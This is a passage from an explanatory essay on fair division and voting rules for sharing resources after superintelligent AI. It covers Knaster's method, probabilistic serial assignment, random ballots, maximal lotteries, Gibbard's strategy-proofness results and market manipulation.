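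For the auction to work well, bidders need a fair idea of what they will want, which is hard to know when buying a galaxy for the next ten billion years. They must also care mainly about what they own themselves. Ann's near unit may lose much of its appeal if Ben builds something dangerous nearby, and the envy test doesn't account for this because it compares only what people hold.

### Things that only one person can have

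Market prices can also fail when something cannot be divided. Suppose Ann and Ben each have one token, and both want the same island and nothing else. At any price up to one token both will try to buy it, and at any higher price neither can. A superintelligence might be able to make a perfect replica, but this wouldn't help if both want the original because their ancestors lived there.

If people also own something that works as money, such as a share of energy, one of them can have the island and compensate the others. Knaster devised a way to do this. MacTutor's *Knaster*, an online history of mathematics article, introduces it with three children who inherit their parents' house. Say they value the house at $300,000, $240,000 and $180,000, so that by their own valuations a fair third is worth $100,000, $80,000 and $60,000. The highest bidder takes the house and pays in $200,000, which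 is her valuation minus her third. The other two take their thirds from this payment, and all three split the remaining $60,000 equally. The winner therefore pays $180,000 net for the house, and the other two receive $100,000 and $80,000.

All three have more than a third by their own measure, so the result is proportional. It isn't envy-free, because the child with $80,000 would rather have the $100,000. The children can avoid this by selling the house to the highest bidder at a single price and dividing the proceeds equally. At $240,000, each receives $80,000, so the winner pays $160,000 net. She prefers the house at that price, the lowest bidder prefers the money, and the middle bidder is indifferent. In either scheme, bidders may gain by bidding less than the house is worth to them.

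The same idea works for several unlike things. In *Fair rents*, Fremlin (2003) considers seven students who share a house with seven bedrooms and a fixed total rent. Under suitable conditions, they can always set the seven rents and assign the rooms so that nobody would prefer another room at its rent. A group could share out seven unlike planets in the same way, charging more for the popular ones. Compensation fails when no payment is enough. For example, a pilgrim who wants one holy site and has no use for extra stars gains nothing from the proceeds of selling the site.

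People can also share an indivisible place by taking turns, and could even use cut-and-choose to divide the calendar. Turns don't have to be equally long. If Ann and Ben both discount the future by 1 per cent a year, the first 70 years on the island are worth about as much to them as all the years afterwards, so one could take the first 70 and the other could have the island forever after. If Ben doesn't discount the future at all, he will gladly take the later turn. Even if everyone wanted the same place, each of 8.3 billion people could have it for about 44 days over a billion years. Turns work badly if one holder can use the place up, for example by mining a moon or building over a wilderness, because the next person doesn't get the same thing.

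### Drawing an order of choice

When payments and turns are unsuitable, people can draw lots. In random serial dictatorship, the organisers draw a random order, and each person in turn takes whatever they like best from what is left. Each person chooses only what they receive, whereas in a random ballot one randomly drawn vote decides for the whole group.

*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) proposed an alternative, the probabilistic serial method. It can give everyone better chances, as in this example with four people and four places. Ann and Abe rank the coast first, then the lake, the forest and the desert. Ben and Bea rank the lake first, then the coast, the desert and the forest.

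If the organisers draw a random order and Ann and Abe come first, Ann takes the coast and Abe takes the lake. If Ben and Bea come first, Ben may take the lake and Bea the coast. So before the draw, Abe has some chance of getting the lake and Bea has an equal chance of getting the coast. They would both like to swap these chances, but the random order doesn't let them.

The probabilistic serial method treats each place as a supply of 100 percentage points of probability. Everyone collects points at the same speed, always from the place they like best among those with any left. Ann and Abe collect from the coast while Ben and Bea collect from the lake, and both supplies run out when each person has 50 points. Ann and Abe's next choice, the lake, is gone, so they move on to the forest, while Ben and Bea move on to the desert. Each person ends up with a 50% chance of each of two places, and the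 organisers can hold the lottery with a single coin toss. On heads, Ann gets the coast, Abe the forest, Ben the lake and Bea the desert. On tails, Ann and Abe swap places, and so do Ben and Bea.

| Each person's chance of getting their | Random serial dictatorship | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 5 in 12 | 6 in 12 |
| Second choice | 1 in 12 | none |
| Third choice | 5 in 12 | 6 in 12 |
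| Fourth choice | 1 in 12 | none |

Before the draw, all four people are better off under the probabilistic serial method, because each has a higher chance of getting their first choice, the same chance of getting one of their top two, and no risk of getting their last. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call an assignment of chances ordinally efficient when no other assignment improves on it in this way. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, explain that when people rank the objects without ties, the method always achieves this and nobody prefers another person's chances. They extend the method to rankings with ties. However, people can gain by giving a false ranking under the probabilistic serial method, which is never possible when they choose in a random order.

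The absence of envy lasts only until the toss, after which whoever got the forest or the desert will envy the person with the coast or the lake. Both methods also use only rankings, so Ann gets the same chance of the coast as Abe even if she longs for it and he only slightly prefers it to the forest. A market in which everyone buys chances with an equal budget of tokens could take this into account. Ann would spend most of her tokens on the coast, and Abe would buy a larger chance of something that costs less.

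### What a superintelligence could and could not settle

A superintelligence would probably make the calculations much easier. AI has already helped with the mathematics. Ye and Bai report that ChatGPT produced a complete protocol early in their project, which became the "conceptual backbone" of their own much faster one, and that Claude later found a gap in the first version of their paper. This is their own account of one project, and they did most of the later work themselves. A far more capable system might find methods that need close to the theoretical minimum number of questions, and it could also find market prices for billions of people and many kinds of galaxy.

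Learning what people value would become easier too. Aziz and Mackenzie limit themselves to simple questions because nobody could write down a complete valuation of every part of a complex resource. A delegate that knew Ann well enough could supply one for her. The organisers could then calculate the shares without a long interview, so the question counts above would matter much less. Someone would still have to decide whether the delegate should report valuations based on what Ann asks for or on her extrapolated volition, since the two may differ.

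Better computation and complete knowledge of people's wishes would not settle which standard of fairness to use. Thomson (2007) surveys several in *Fair Allocation Rules*. One compares each person's portion with an equal share of everything. Another, "no-domination", forbids giving one person more of every good than another person gets. A third forbids envy, and others compare groups. Different divisions may satisfy many of these standards equally well.

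Suppose Ann again values the near unit at 3 and the far one at 1, but her neighbour Carl values each at 1. In an equal-budget market, Ann buys the near unit and Carl buys the far one. Ann then has 75 per cent of the total value she sees in the two units, and Carl has 50 per cent of his. If Ann instead gave Carl a fifth of the near unit, each would have 60 per cent. Both divisions are efficient and envy-free, but the first gives Ann and Carl equal purchasing power, while the second makes them equally satisfied. A superintelligence could know everything they want and still need somebody to tell it which kind of equality to aim for.

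## How does a random ballot work, and when is a chance as good as a share?

A random ballot requires only that each person name their favourite option and that an official draw one ballot, whereas dividing resources fairly may require bids, valuations or answers to a long list of questions.

Every ballot has the same chance of being drawn, so the method treats all voters alike, and an option's chance equals the proportion of voters who put it first. Each extra supporter therefore raises that chance by the same amount. If one archive supporter in the ten-person example switched to gardens, the chance of gardens would rise from 60 to 70 per cent. Under majority rule, that seventh vote would change nothing, because the sixth had already given gardens a majority.

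Gardens would also keep their 60 per cent if their supporters split evenly between rose gardens and vegetable gardens. If the option with the most votes won instead, rose gardens, vegetable gardens and archives would tie on three votes each.

After the draw, there is no other outcome that all ten people would prefer. If the official draws the wilderness ballot, nine people are disappointed, but any change would make the tenth worse off. A change could help some people without hurting anyone, however, if the person whose ballot is drawn has more than one favourite. Suppose she likes marsh and forest equally and writes "marsh", while the other nine prefer forest. Switching to forest would then help nine people and leave her no worse off. To avoid this, the organisers can let people name several equal favourites and have the next person drawn choose between them.

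Brandl, Brandt and Seedig explain in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that the random ballot is also strategy-proof, meaning that voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. A theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 implies that no other method combines all these advantages when there are three or more options.

### A compromise that nobody writes down

Suppose the ten people also consider a park with an archive in the middle and wild woodland around the edges. Everyone rates it 0.8, on a scale where their favourite is worth 1 and the other options 0. The park is nobody's favourite, so nobody writes it down and the official cannot draw it. The random ballot gives a garden supporter an expected utility of 0.6, an archive supporter 0.3 and the wilderness supporter 0.1, so all ten would be better off with the park.

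Replacing the ballot with the park is therefore a Pareto improvement ex ante. It stops being one after the official draws a ballot, because the winner would drop from 1 to 0.8. A method can guarantee that no outcome is wasteful after the draw and still use a lottery that everyone would have rejected beforehand.

How often this happens depends on how good the compromises are and how large the biggest group is. If everyone rated the park at 0.5, the garden supporters would prefer their 60 per cent chance of gardens. If nine of the ten wanted gardens, they would prefer a 90 per cent chance of gardens even to a park they rated at 0.8. Majority rule does no better here, since the six garden supporters can vote for gardens.

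The ten people could agree on the park before the draw. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, describe two ways to make such agreement part of the voting method. In the first, the Nash Lottery, everyone rates every option, and the organisers set each option's chance to maximise the product of the voters' expected ratings. If the park is certain, each person's expected rating is 0.8, and the product of all ten is about 0.11. The random ballot's chances give about 0.0001, and gardens for certain give zero, because four people would get nothing they value. No mixture does better than the park for certain. If the park isn't available, the best chances are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the same as in a random ballot.

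Their second method, MaxParC, treats each rating as a conditional promise. A voter who rates the park at 5 out of 100 will approve it if fewer than 5 per cent of voters withhold approval. An official then draws one ballot, and the AI carries out the option on it that has the most approvals overall, counting only options that ballot approves. If all ten people rate the park at 5, everyone approves it and it wins whichever ballot is drawn. If the wilderness supporter rates it at zero, 10 per cent of voters have refused, the other nine promises lapse, and she is back to a 10 per cent chance of wilderness. The low ratings matter because if the other nine had rated the park at 80, their promises would still have held after she refused. She would then have had a 10 per cent chance of wilderness and a 90 per cent chance of the park, which is slightly better for her than the park for certain.

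Heitzig and Simmons compared ten voting methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They scored each voter's satisfaction from zero for their least preferred option to 100 per cent for their favourite. Average satisfaction was about 67 per cent when the option with the most votes won, 61 per cent under the Nash Lottery and MaxParC, and 57 per cent under the random ballot. A majority of the simulated voters usually preferred the results of majority-based methods, but those methods left some voters much worse off than average. Under range voting, where the option with the highest total rating wins, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter was usually at least seven times what the average voter would have lost under MaxParC. These figures depend heavily on the preferences Heitzig and Simmons gave the simulated voters, so they are weak evidence about how real people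 would feel about a decision on this scale.

### Maximal lotteries

The main alternative to the random ballot is the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984. Each person ranks all the options, and for each pair the organisers count how many more people prefer one option to the other. A maximal lottery gives each option a chance of being chosen, set so that no single option or other lottery beats it on average in these head-to-head votes.

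The method is most useful when majorities form a circle. In the earlier example, where gardens had four first choices and the other two options had three each, gardens beat archives by four votes, archives beat wilderness by four, and wilderness beat gardens by two. This is like rock, paper, scissors, where a predictable player loses, but nobody can do better on average than a player who chooses moves at random in the right proportions.

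With three options in a circle, each option's chance should be proportional to the margin between the other two. The proportions are 4 for gardens, 2 for archives and 4 for wilderness, or 40, 20 and 40 per cent. This lottery ties with choosing gardens for certain. It has a 20 per cent chance of archives, which lose to gardens by four votes, and a 40 per cent chance of wilderness, which beats gardens by two, so the average loss and the average gain are both 0.8 votes. The lottery also ties with choosing archives or wilderness for certain. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 proves that a maximal lottery always exists, however many options there are.

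If a majority puts the same option first, though, a maximal lottery always picks that option. Suppose 51 per cent of people want gardens and 49 per cent want archives. Gardens win the head-to-head vote, so any lottery with some chance of archives would lose on average to one that always picks gardens. The only maximal lottery is therefore the one that always picks gardens. If two people in every hundred switched from gardens to archives, it would always pick archives instead.

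| Preferences | Random ballot | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of 4, 3 and 3 | gardens 40%, archives 30%, wilderness 30% | gardens 40%, archives 20%, wilderness 40% |
| 51% for gardens, 49% for archives | gardens 51%, archives 49% | gardens for certain |
| Split of 6, 3 and 1, with the park as everyone's second choice | gardens 60%, archives 30%, wilderness 10% | gardens for certain |
| Split of 4, 3 and 3, with the park as everyone's second choice | gardens 40%, archives 30%, wilderness 30% | park for certain |

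In the last row, the park beats gardens by six votes to four and each of the others by seven to three. Maximal lotteries can therefore pick a compromise that the random ballot misses, but only when no majority shares a favourite.

The theoretical case for maximal lotteries rests on two consistency requirements. First, if two groups voting separately would choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when they vote together. Second, adding variants of an option, such as rose gardens and vegetable gardens, shouldn't change the chances of the other options, and the variants should divide their combined chance in the same proportions as if people had voted on them alone. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that only maximal lotteries meet both requirements, given some mild background conditions. This extends an earlier result by Brandl and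 colleagues to the standard setting with a finite number of voters.

The random ballot meets the first requirement but fails the second. Suppose the six garden supporters all prefer roses, while the other four people would rather have vegetables if there must be a garden. In a vote on those two alone, the random ballot would give roses a 60 per cent chance and vegetables 40. The second requirement would then split the 60 per cent chance of a garden into 36 for roses and 24 for vegetables. But in the full vote roses get the whole 60 per cent, because the other four people write down archives or wilderness. This isn't obviously a fault, since many people would think that garden supporters should decide what to grow if one of their ballots is drawn.

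A more practical advantage of maximal lotteries is that they use chance only when no option beats or ties with every other. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies, which concluded that circular majorities are probably not widespread in practice. They also report simulations with 15 voters in which one option beat all the others 98 per cent of the time when there were three options, but only 59 per cent when there were fifty. A superintelligence could offer people far more than fifty possible futures, so circular majorities might be more common. Anyone who wants a lottery to protect minorities should still prefer the random ballot, because a maximal lottery gives a minority no protection against a united majority.

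### Ten units for certain, or a chance of a hundred

Brandl and colleagues point out that the percentages in these methods can also stand for portions of time or of a budget. Sixty, thirty and ten per cent could be the chances in a random ballot or the shares in a division. Whether people should prefer the ballot or the division depends on how the value of resources rises with the amount.

Suppose ten people have 100 units between them. Each could have 10 units for certain or a one-in-ten chance of directing all 100.

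| How value rises with resources | Value of a sure 10 units | Expected value of a one-in-ten chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In line with resources | 10 | 10 |
| As the square root of resources | 3.16 | 1 |
| Worth 1 from 50 units upwards, nothing below that | 0 | 0.1 |

A chance is exactly as good as a share for someone in the first row, who might want as many happy beings as possible to exist and think that twice the resources would do twice the good. Someone in the second row gains less and less from each extra unit and would swap the chance for a single sure unit. Someone in the third row has a project that is useless below a certain size, such as a wilderness large enough for herds to migrate across.

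In the second row, an equal share is worth more than an equal chance by a factor of the square root of the number of people. That factor is 3.16 for ten people and about 91,000 for 8.3 billion. Someone with these preferences would trade a one-in-8.3-billion chance of all 20 billion reachable galaxies for about 29 stars.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect that most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. They offer this as a plausible assumption and cite no survey, but few people seem likely to choose the gamble.

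They also argue that when resources are abundant, sharing requires giving up only a small fraction of them. Many wishes are "resource-satiable", meaning that a limited amount of resources can fulfil them almost completely. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5 per cent of it could pay everyone then alive $40,000 a year. It would matter most that a rich enough state gave something rather than nothing, and it might not matter much whether it gave 0.1 or 10 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues call a future in which wishes that need so few resources are fulfilled "epsilon-magnanimous", after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity.

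People can therefore combine shares with a ballot. Suppose they divided 1 per cent of the affectable universe equally and held a random ballot for the rest. Each person would be certain to get about 2.4 billion stars, more than enough for nearly all ordinary wishes, and the winner of the ballot would still direct the other 99 per cent. A kind winner might provide for everyone anyway, but with a reserved share nobody would have to rely on that. The argument doesn't extend to wishes that other people intrinsically oppose, because no amount of resources can satisfy both sides.

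### One draw or many

Another way to make a random ballot less all-or-nothing is to divide the resources into parts and hold a separate draw for each. The table shows the prospects of one of the ten people when the resources total 100 units.

| Method | Chance of getting nothing | Expected value if value rises as the square root | Chance of at least 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for 100 units | 90% | 1 | 10% |
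| Ten draws for 10 units each | 35% | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| A hundred draws for 1 unit each | about 1 in 38,000 | 3.1 | almost none |
| Equal shares | none | 3.16 | none |

The average is 10 units in every row, but with more draws the result is more likely to be close to it. This helps people who are cautious about risk and hurts anyone who needs at least 50 units. Brandl and colleagues therefore think lotteries suit decisions that recur often, such as where coworkers have lunch, and expect that most people would find them highly controversial for choosing an American president. In Heitzig and Simmons's example, few people would advise a newly married couple to toss a coin once to decide who runs the household for good. Tossing a coin over each everyday disagreement would be much more reasonable, since the stakes are lower and the wins even out.

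Drawing lots gives people nearly equal shares only if each person can expect to win many draws, however many draws there are in total. If the organisers drew one of 8.3 billion ballots for each of the 20 billion galaxies, the average person would win 2.4 galaxies, but about 9 per cent of people, or some 750 million, would win none. If they held a draw for each star, nearly everyone would be within a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of the average. Their stars would be scattered across billions of light years, though, so most people would presumably want to swap them for stars that are closer together.

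The results also even out only if the draws are independent and all of them take place. Someone who won an early draw might use the AI to cancel the later ones, so the common limits would have to protect the whole series. Some decisions are made only once, such as choosing a single permanent instruction for a superintelligence. With only one draw, the results can't even out, and nearly everyone will lose.

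### Trading chances for shares

People with different attitudes to risk could do better by trading before a draw. Suppose each of the ten people has an equal chance of directing the 100 units. Five cautious people might agree to divide the units equally if any of them wins. Each then has a 50 per cent chance of 20 units. If value rises as the square root of the units, this is worth 2.2 to each of them, compared with 1 without the agreement. If all ten join, each is certain to get 10 units, as in an equal division.

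People who start with equal shares can, conversely, trade them for a chance at more. Five people who each need 50 units could pool their 10-unit shares and draw lots for the total. Each would have a 20 per cent chance of 50 units, twice their chance of getting enough in a random ballot for everything. The other five could keep their sure 10 units. So where resources are divisible and people may trade them, equal shares look like the better starting point, since people who want to gamble can do so without exposing anyone else to the risk. A ban on selling shares, which some people want for other reasons, would need an exception for this kind of pooling.

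Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a trade made before anyone knows how many resources there will be. Annie and Bob each expect 100 units if resources are plentiful and 10 if they are scarce, with equal odds. Annie values each extra unit equally. Bob is more cautious and values each tenfold increase equally. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if resources are plentiful and she will give him 8 if they are scarce. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls from 55 to 44, but he is now sure of at least 18 units instead of 10. He valued the original gamble as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and he values the new one as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

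Such trades have to happen while the outcome is uncertain, because a side that is certain to win has nothing to gain from a deal. Forethought applies this to two great powers that each have an even chance of overwhelming the other. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If both are as cautious as Bob, each would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, so both would much prefer a deal that gives them 5,000 each. Both would still prefer an even split if one side's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, but above about 92 per cent the stronger side would refuse.

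The argument against binding deals at this stage is that people may not understand what they are giving up. People who buy insurance accept that they might not need it, but Forethought is more concerned about people who later realise that they reasoned poorly from the start, for example because they never thought about what they could do with a galaxy. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen an equal number of vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who made the same mistake with their claims on space might never recover, because AI would have left them little chance to earn the money back.

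Forethought therefore suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual claim, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known when they made them. It is confident that allowing some early deals with the right safeguards is much better than allowing none, but less sure which to allow. Such deals would also be hard to enforce. Courts in most common-law countries generally don't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and someone who had just won control of a superintelligence could ignore a court anyway. A group that pooled its chances would need the AI to have instructions, before the draw, to divide the winnings.

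A random ballot puts less pressure on people to agree early than a contest between great powers does. As a contest develops, one side may pull ahead and lose interest in a deal. In a random ballot, everyone's chances stay equal until the draw, and the organisers decide when to hold it. They could give people years to think, allow trades only towards the end of that period, and refuse to set a date until people understood what they were trading. The drawback would be a longer wait, during which someone might try to seize the resources.

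## Do shares and lotteries give people a reason to misstate what they want?

Any scheme that responds to people's wishes has to find out what they are, and under some schemes people can gain by misstating them. Suppose four of the ten people want gardens, three want archives and three want wilderness, and the wilderness supporters prefer archives to gardens. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, gardens win if everyone votes honestly. If the wilderness supporters vote for archives instead, archives win by six votes to four, and they get their second choice rather than their last. Even one wilderness supporter can gain by switching alone, because her vote ties archives with gardens at four each. If the organisers break ties by tossing a coin, the chance that archives win rises from zero to one half.

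Under a random ballot, the same switch from wilderness to archives can only hurt her. Gardens keep their 40 per cent chance because four people still name them. Archives rise from 30 to 40 per cent and wilderness falls from 30 to 20, so she has moved ten percentage points from her favourite to her second choice. If all three wilderness supporters switch, wilderness has no chance and gardens still have 40 per cent.

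### Which voting methods make honesty safe?

Many other voting methods share this problem with plurality voting. Majority rule gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences when there are only two options, but a third option makes this harder to avoid. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a method picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and three or more outcomes are possible, then either someone can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences or one person always gets their favourite of those outcomes. A method that avoids both problems must therefore use chance.

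Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out how much chance helps to prevent strategic voting. The random ballot is strategy-proof, and so is a method in which the organisers draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. A voter who lies about that pair can only swing the result towards the option she likes less. Tossing a coin to choose between these two methods is also strategy-proof. Gibbard called all three "unattractive". The obvious fault of the random pair is that even if all ten people ranked gardens first of three options, there would be a one-in-three chance that the pair left gardens out.

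Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that every strategy-proof method using ranked ballots is a lottery over rules, each of which either can be influenced by only one voter or has only two possible outcomes.

The proof starts with a voter who swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot. Suppose a wilderness supporter swaps archives and gardens, her second and third choices. If this changed the chance of wilderness, someone who cared only about wilderness would rank the other two in whichever order helped it, regardless of her real preference between them. So under a strategy-proof method, the swap can move probability only between archives and gardens. The swap must also never move probability away from the option she raised, or she could help an option by ranking it lower.

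Gibbard then shows that the amount of probability the swap moves is the sum of two quantities, one that depends only on her own ballot and one that depends only on how each voter ranks archives against gardens. The quantities of the first kind combine into one rule for each voter, which only that voter can influence. Those of the second kind combine into one rule for each pair of options, which always picks one of the two. These rules and a lottery that no ballot affects add up to the original method.

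Suppose the method must also satisfy a Pareto condition, so that an option has no chance if everyone prefers some other option to it. This eliminates the two-outcome rules when there are three or more options, because everyone might prefer a third option to both. It also means that a one-voter rule must always choose the deciding voter's favourite. If that voter prefers gardens to archives, everyone else might too, and then archives must have no chance. Because the other ballots don't affect the result, archives must have no chance even when the others disagree, and the same argument excludes every option except the deciding voter's favourite. The only remaining methods select a voter with fixed probabilities and choose that voter's favourite. If the method treats all voters alike, each has an equal chance of being selected, which makes it the random ballot.

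Using chance only sparingly doesn't help. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, found that a method that does this and respects unanimous wishes is either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

The random ballot's main weakness is that it misses compromises such as the park, and Gibbard also proved that no strategy-proof method can fix this. With three or more options, a strategy-proof method must have a fixed dictator if it never produces a lottery that everyone would exchange for a different one. Suppose one voter has a 30 per cent chance of deciding and everyone else agrees on a rival option. A compromise that he rates above 0.3 and the others rate above 0.7 would be better for everyone than the draw, yet it has no chance of winning. Anyone who wants the park has to accept either some manipulation or a separate agreement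 before the draw.

Ties cause a further difficulty. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no version of the random ballot that lets people declare ties is both strategy-proof and efficient, judged by people's chances before the draw. Letting a second voter choose between the first one's equal favourites keeps the method strategy-proof, but sometimes a different lottery could improve some people's chances without worsening anyone else's.

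### Does it help to report how much people care?

Even if people rate the options to show how strongly they prefer them, the only strategy-proof methods that always choose an option when everyone likes it best are still lotteries over dictators. Aanund Hylland showed this in an unpublished paper of 1980, and *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a simpler proof for people who each have a single favourite.

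The Nash Lottery, which sets each option's chance from everyone's ratings, can reward exaggeration. In the case of six, three and one, honest ratings make the park certain, which is worth 0.8 to each person. If the wilderness supporter falsely rates the park at zero, the park gets a 90 per cent chance and wilderness gets 10 per cent. By her true ratings, this is worth 0.82 to her, while the other nine fall to 0.72 each. Any of the others could also gain by telling the same lie alone. If all ten told it, the chances would be the same as in a random ballot, which is worse than the park for everyone.

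Dutta and colleagues found a small exception. Their proof relies on people who like their second choice almost as much as their favourite, so they also considered a case in which any two different ratings must differ by a minimum amount. With two people, three options and a minimum gap of 0.1, one strategy-proof method gives up to about a 9 per cent chance to a compromise that both people rate at 0.5 or more. With a gap of 0.01, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. The exception would almost disappear if a delegate could detect tiny differences in how much its owner liked two options.

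### How Ann can manipulate a market

Fixed equal shares without trade are strategy-proof because people's reports don't affect what they receive. Under this rule, Ann and Ben each get a portion worth 2. In a market with equal budgets, they each get 3 if both report honestly, but either can do better by lying.

Suppose Ann claims to value the far unit one and a half times as much as the near unit. At the old prices of one token each, she and Ben would both ask for the far unit, so the organisers raise its price to 1.2 tokens and lower the near unit's price to 0.8. Ben's token buys five sixths of the far unit. Ann pays 0.8 for the whole near unit and spends her remaining 0.2 on the last sixth of the far one. Her portion is really worth about 3.17 to her, and Ben's is worth 2.5 to him.

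| What they report | Price of near and far | True value to Ann | True value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ann says far is worth 1.5 times near | 0.8 and 1.2 | 3.17 | 2.5 |
| Ann says far is worth 2.9 times near | 0.51 and 1.49 | 3.33 | 2.02 |
| Ann says far is worth 4 times near | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Each overstates the other's favourite by 1.5 times | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

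Ann can misstate her tastes and leave Ben with barely more than the 2 he would have had without trade, but she has to know his tastes to do it. If she claims to like the far unit even more than he does, she ends up with two thirds of it and none of the near unit. If they both misstate their tastes this way, each gets the unit the other wanted, and both do worse than they would have without trading.

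No better-designed market can remove the problem entirely. In *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies* (1990), Lin Zhou proved that when two people divide several goods, any method that is both efficient and strategy-proof gives everything to one of them. His proof allowed for a wide range of tastes, but Schummer's *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains* (1997) showed that the result holds even for tastes as simple as Ann's and Ben's, where each unit of a good has a constant value, and even if only four such sets of tastes are possible for each person.

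For two goods, Schummer first shows that an efficient, strategy-proof method must produce one fixed division whenever Ann is relatively keener on the near unit than Ben is, and one fixed division whenever she is less keen. Suppose they have the same tastes. Either of them could get either fixed division by pretending to be slightly more or less keen on the near unit, so the honest result must be at least as good for each of them as either fixed division. But when tastes are the same, anything one person gains the other loses, so both fixed divisions must be exactly as good as the honest result. This has to be true whatever tastes they share, which is possible only if the two fixed divisions are the same. That single division must be efficient both when Ann is keener on the near unit and when Ben is, so it must give one person everything.

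A group can still have a strategy-proof method if it accepts some waste. Schummer describes a result by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson on trading at exchange rates that the organisers fix in advance. If Ann and Ben each start with half of each unit and may swap near for far at one to one, they will swap everything and reach 3 each, and neither can change the rate by lying. Waste occurs when the rate doesn't suit their tastes. If Ben instead valued near at 2 and far at 1, both would want to buy near and they wouldn't trade, although both would gain if Ben gave Ann one part near for two and a half parts far.

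Lotteries over indivisible places face a similar limit. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more people, no method of assigning chances is ordinally efficient and strategy-proof while treating people with the same preferences alike. Their own probabilistic serial method is not strategy-proof. Take the earlier case in which Ann and Abe rank the coast first and the lake second, but suppose Ben and Bea, who rank the lake first, now rank the coast last. If Ann is honest, she has a 50 per cent chance of the coast and a 50 per cent chance of the forest. If she claims to like the lake best, she collects a one-in-three chance of it before it runs out, then moves to the coast, where only Abe has been collecting. She ends up with a one-in-three chance each of the coast, the lake and the forest. She gains if she values the lake at more than the average of the coast and the forest.

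### Does the problem disappear among billions of people?

Ann's trick fails if the market also has a second person with her tastes, a second person with Ben's, and a second unit of each kind. If she again says that far is worth one and a half times near, the prices again become 0.8 for near and 1.2 for far. But the other person with her tastes buys one and a quarter near units at the lower price. That leaves Ann with three quarters of a near unit and a third of a far one, worth about 2.58 to her, instead of the 3 she would get by telling the truth. No other false exchange rate would help her.

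*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016; published 2019) shows that something similar is true of many methods. A method is strategy-proof in the large if reporting honestly becomes the best strategy as the population grows, for anyone who knows at most the general distribution of other people's reports. A false report could help Ann by getting her a portion suited to someone else's tastes, but if the method is envy-free, she doesn't prefer anyone else's portion to her own. It could also help by shifting the prices, but one report among billions barely moves them. For envy-free methods, the most she can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the population, so the limit for 8.3 billion people is about 1/9,000 of the limit for 100. Equal-budget markets and the probabilistic serial method are both strategy-proof in the large.

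The distinction fits much of the evidence from real institutions. Azevedo and Budish cite studies that found negligible underbidding in government bond auctions where every winner pays the same price, even with only 13 bidders. Studies found considerable underbidding when each winner pays their own bid, because a bidder can then gain without affecting anyone else's price. Under a school assignment method once used in Boston, some parents put an unpopular school first because they expected to miss out on popular ones. Less sophisticated parents wasted their top choices on schools their children couldn't get into, and some got none of the schools they asked for. But strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee honesty. Surveys have found young American doctors misreporting their preferences to a hospital matching system even though honesty was their best policy.

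This is a good answer for ordinary resources, but it assumes that the number of kinds of goods stays fixed as the population grows. A billion people might bid for energy while only three want a particular holy site, and each of those three could still affect its price.

Large numbers discourage lying less in voting than in a market. In a market, Ann's report determines her own portion, so a lie that fails to move prices leaves her worse off. A single voter in a huge plurality election almost never changes the result, so she gains or loses almost nothing by lying. In the rare cases where her vote matters, a wilderness supporter still does better by naming archives. McLennan (2007), in *Manipulation in Elections with Uncertain Preferences*, considered voters who know only the general pattern of other people's preferences. Even if a method only has to make honesty the best choice for voters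 with this limited knowledge, the random ballot is the only one that satisfies the Pareto condition and treats all voters alike.

### What if the AI can tell what people want?

A superintelligence might know people's preferences without asking. If nobody could mislead it, the organisers could use the Nash Lottery or an equal-budget market without worrying about false reports. The case for the random ballot would then be much weaker, because it misses compromises and makes up for this mainly by giving people no reason to lie.

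If the AI learns what people want by watching their behaviour, Ann can act as though she loves distant galaxies. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended his analysis from ranked ballots to methods in which each person chooses from any finite set of actions. Buying books about Andromeda is such an action, so the theorem still applies when observation replaces a questionnaire, if people know that the AI is watching. Keeping up the act might be expensive, but the prospect of a galaxy could justify the expense.

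An AI that read brains directly would be harder to fool. People might still have trouble trusting it, because Ann can check what she wrote on her ballot but can't easily check the AI's estimate of how much she likes parks. The AI would also need to distinguish what she wants from what she has trained herself to want.

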